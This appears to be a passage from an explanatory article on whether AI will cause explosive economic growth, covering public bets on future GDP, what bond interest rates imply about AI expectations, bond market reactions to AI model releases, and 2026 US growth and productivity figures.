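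It does show the same split, though. Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group used a different reference class, what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

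The essay's writer must be Matt Clancy, because he calls himself a sceptic and mentions taking part in Asterisk's 2023 debate, where Clancy was Besiroglu's opponent. Clancy thinks the two camps are still repeating their 2023 arguments because those arguments are weak. In Jones and Tonetti's model, which he gives as an example, growth becomes explosive under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others. When the evidence is weak, people should stay close to their initial views, which he thinks come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it about AI.

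He is right that a model that allows both outcomes shouldn't move anyone much by itself. But his own figures from the tournament suggest that starting beliefs aren't the whole explanation. People who agree on how strong a piece of evidence is should multiply their odds by the same factor, wherever they start. The superforecasters went from 5 to 2.5 percent, roughly halving their odds. The same update would have taken the AI experts from 25 percent to about 14, but they didn't move. The sample is tiny, but the groups also seem to have disagreed about how strong the arguments were. Loyalty may have played a part too, since in the later collaboration, learning that their peers had changed their forecasts was one of the things most likely to make either group change its own.

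Coey attributes the disagreement mostly to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks, and the 2026 survey of economists described earlier supports him. This fits Clancy's account, because economists' views of how much bottlenecks limit growth may come from long experience of slow growth. Clancy is less hopeful that the two sides can settle the matter than AI Frontiers, which traces the gap to three specific assumptions and argues that each leads to predictions people can already check.

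## Bets, interest rates and growth statistics as tests

Some people on each side have bet money on their predictions. In August 2026 Benjamin Moll offered on X to bet against explosive growth, and within two days he had a deal. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the optimists win if real American GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

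The deal consists of three separate bets. William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each against a total of $200,000 from Andrew Ho, which is five sixths of the sceptics' money. The amounts rise with consumer prices. Nobody has set any money aside, so payment depends on the losers' concern for their reputations.

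For every dollar they risk, the optimists stand to win four. If p is the probability of 15 percent growth, their expected gain per dollar is

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

which is zero when p is 20 percent. Someone who cares only about the expected payout should take the optimists' side if they think the probability is above 20 percent and the sceptics' side if they think it is below. The bet sets a limit on each person's belief but doesn't say what the belief is. MacAskill might think the chance is 25 percent or 90, and Moll might think it is 15 percent or one in a million.

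Even the 20 percent limit is approximate, because the optimists would collect their winnings in a much richer economy, where an extra dollar would probably matter less to them. If it mattered half as much, the break-even probability would be one third. The sceptics could then reasonably take the bet while believing that the chance was 30 percent, since losing would also hurt them less. (If MacAskill wins, Moll pays a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, so MacAskill's own wealth matters less.)

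A win for Moll would count only against forecasts of very fast growth in the next few years, because someone who expects explosive growth in 2036 should also take his side of the bet. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but treats both parties as sincere.

### Caplan's bets

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has made two similar bets with longer deadlines. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes his bet with Matthew Barnett, who expects AI workers to multiply much faster than people can, and an earlier bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of his bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse.

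| Optimist and sceptic | The optimist wins if | Deadline | Stakes, optimist's first | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen; Moll and Andrew Ho | American GDP per person rises 15% above its earlier peak within a year | End of 2033 | $60,000 to $240,000 | 20% |
| Barnett; Caplan | World output in a year is 30% above its earlier peak | Start of 2043 | $500 to $2,000 | 20% |
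| Barnett; Sanders | The same, or world energy use is 30% above its earlier peak | Start of 2043 | $1,000 to $4,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky; Caplan | World output is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 to $5,000 | 17% |

The stakes in Barnett's two bets are shares bought in July 2023, in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index or in the index itself. Caplan chose shares because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. Shares might keep up with a booming economy, which would bring the true break-even closer to 20 percent than in Moll's bet.

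Caplan's main reason for doubt is political. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when building permits can take a decade, though Barnett needs growth of only 30 percent. Ten-year permit delays would severely hinder either rate of growth, but only if they occurred nearly everywhere, as the earlier arithmetic about a single permissive region showed.

The bet with Karnofsky tests total growth over 20 years. World output could quadruple in that time by growing 7.2 percent a year, which isn't explosive, or by growing 3 percent a year for 15 years and 21 percent a year for five. One year of 30 percent growth and 19 ordinary years would win Barnett's bet but leave output at only about 2.3 times its 2024 level. Since Karnofsky also wins if output halves, the 17 percent covers both a boom and a catastrophe. Caplan judges the result himself and has promised to count production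 that official statistics leave out, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes. This addresses Korinek's worry that GDP might miss a separate AI economy.

### What interest rates would do

Only a handful of people have made these bets, but investors hold trillions of dollars in government bonds, whose prices depend partly on what those investors expect. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using bond markets to test forecasts about AI. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in 20 years, or if they expect AI to have killed everyone by then. When fewer people are willing to lend, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation). In early 2023, real rates on loans of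 30 to 50 years were low, so either investors thought such AI was decades away or they had badly mispriced the bonds.

The second possibility is plausible because investors who spot the mistake can't easily profit from it. They could borrow cheaply for 30 years, but the gain would be useless if humanity went extinct and worth little if everyone became rich. They would profit only if other investors came to agree with them well before either happened.

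A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, links growth to interest rates:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an example with ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, in which growth of 1 percent implies an interest rate of 2 percent and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, so expected growth of 30 percent could mean interest rates anywhere from 16 to 151 percent, all far above anything investors have seen in rich countries.

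These numbers apply when investors are certain of the boom. The next table uses the same values of ρ and σ, but for investors who are unsure whether consumption will grow 2 percent a year for 30 years, or 2 percent a year for 20 years and then 30 percent a year for ten.

| Chance investors give to the boom | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
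| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A small chance of explosive growth or extinction barely raises interest rates. If there is a one in ten chance that money will be almost worthless to its owner in 30 years, because everyone will be either rich or dead, a promise of money in 30 years loses about a tenth of its value. That adds about a third of a percentage point to the annual interest rate.

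In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, a Mercatus Center podcast from 31 March 2026, Halperin put the real rate on 30-year American government bonds at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. Long-term rates had risen three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, which he attributed mostly to central banks fighting inflation. He concluded that markets were not expecting 30 percent growth with any confidence, though he thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5 percent. The table also suggests that when other causes can move rates by three points, nobody can tell from rates whether investors give explosive growth no chance or a 20 percent chance. Low rates are therefore evidence against an explosion being likely, but not against it being a serious possibility.

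### Whether growth really raises interest rates

Chow and colleagues checked the link between growth and interest rates in two ways. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds went with faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They also used professional forecasts for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectations of growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by about half a point on average.

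If interest rates rise by half a percentage point for each point of expected growth, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise them by 14 points. Even the lowest estimate implies a rise of nearly six points. But nobody knows whether the relationship holds that far outside the data. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. In the November 2023 draft, the section meant to show that growth causes higher rates was still unfinished.

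Chow and colleagues discuss several cases in which expecting faster growth wouldn't raise interest rates. People would still want to save if future money could buy something they value enormously, such as a cure for ageing, because new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich its owner is. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. A boom that lifted everyone equally also wouldn't reduce saving if people cared only about how they compared with their neighbours. Extinction risk would still raise interest rates in both these cases. Finally, if AI made the future more uncertain, people might save more as a precaution.

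A 2026 paper by Maresca, whose abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), goes further. In its model, growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. The result depends on differences between households. If AI enriches people who own shares and leaves others worse off, the others will want safe bonds, and that demand can keep interest rates low even during a boom. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has the kind of inequality that could produce this effect.

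A rise in interest rates could also be mistaken for a sign that most investors expect faster growth. Halperin points out that technology companies are borrowing huge sums to build data centres, which is probably already pushing up rates.

Chow and colleagues think share prices are a worse test than interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. The company that built the decisive AI might also be privately owned, or a government might seize its profits.

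### How bond markets react to new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examines how bond yields changed when companies released new AI models. A 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if AI news made investors expect explosive growth. They fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

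Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how they affected forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. After 17 of the releases, forecasters expected general artificial intelligence sooner, and after 13 they expected it later. Yields fell mainly around the 17. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random ones. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4 percent of the time. With 30 days on either side, it would do so about 13 percent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

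In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Neither reading is believable if every release had the average effect and nothing offset it. Thirty releases would then have lowered expected growth by 1.5 points, most of the usual 2 percent, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 3 points. For that chance to fall so far, investors would have to have thought an extreme outcome quite likely before ChatGPT came out.

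Releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have offset the falls. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields rose after these releases, so the combined effect of all releases is hard to distinguish from zero. Andrews and Farboodi also mention explanations for the falls that are compatible with faster growth, including Maresca's. Rich households might save most of their gains, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Bond investors seem to pay attention to AI, but if good news about AI can lower interest rates for reasons like these, low rates are weaker evidence against explosive growth than Chow and colleagues first thought.

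### Nordhaus's warning signs

William Nordhaus looked for evidence in economic statistics instead of financial markets. In his model, growth eventually accelerates without limit if computing can easily replace other inputs. Well before then, spending should shift towards goods that rely heavily on computing, and productivity and wage growth should speed up. Capital's share of income should rise, the stock of capital should grow faster than output, and information technology should make up a growing share of that stock. The price of capital goods should also fall at an increasing rate.

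Nordhaus found that two of the signs had appeared, since capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising. Most of the others were missing, including the most important one, faster productivity growth. The two rising trends were so slow that he put a singularity about a century or more away.

Anyone can repeat Nordhaus's tests, but as Chow and colleagues note, he tested only one of many possible sets of assumptions. The signs he looked for appear early only if computing replaces other inputs gradually. They could come late if machine workers have little effect until they are cheaper than people, as with the land-free production method in Hansen and Prescott's model. Jones and Tonetti's figures still support his conclusion, because computers' share of business income fell, whereas it should have risen if computing were easily replacing everything else.

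### The latest figures

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1 percent over the three months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA had first estimated the annual rate at 3.4 percent. The annual rate in the second quarter was 2.2 percent, and BEA attributes the acceleration mainly to investment and government spending.

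One quarter's growth is a poor guide to the trend. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives annual growth rates of 0.1 percent for the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent for the second, and 0.2 percent for the fourth. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cites an estimate that growth would slow to 2.9 percent in the last quarter of 2026.

Productivity, or output per hour of work, is closer to what Nordhaus wanted to measure. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6 percent figure came out before BEA raised its estimate of output, so it may be revised up. In March 2026, BLS had put average growth over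 the current business cycle at 2.2 percent a year. It had also raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2025 to an annual rate of 5.2 percent, but that quarter did not start a boom, as productivity grew only 2.1 percent over the following year. Growth of about 2 percent a year is close to the American average since the Second World War.

### Ordinary growth before full automation

These figures already make the fastest forecasts look wrong. GATE's default settings projected world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which would now require an enormous jump within a year. The optimists in Moll's bet have more time. To rise smoothly from 2 percent in 2026 to 15 percent in 2033, growth per person would have to increase by a third every year, reaching about 3.6 percent in 2028 and 6.3 percent in 2030. A sudden jump in the last year or two would also win the bet, but a gradual acceleration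 should be clearly visible before the end of the decade.

The same figures are very weak evidence about growth after full automation, because people still do nearly all the work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that Americans used AI for about 1.4 percent of their work in mid-2026. If AI made that work a third more productive, output would rise by about half a percent in total, spread over several years. People who expect full automation to cause explosive growth should therefore have forecast much the same figures for 2026 as people who don't.

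Growth rates might not distinguish between them for some time. On the most pessimistic of the earlier bottleneck assumptions, machines could take over half of human work in 15 years while the economy grew only about 4 percent a year, which would look like a strong but ordinary boom. Automating 90 percent of tasks in that time would be a much better test, because even on the same assumptions it would add about 7 points a year to growth. If that happened and growth stayed at 2 or 3 percent, bottlenecks would have to be even tighter than Jones and Tonetti assume.
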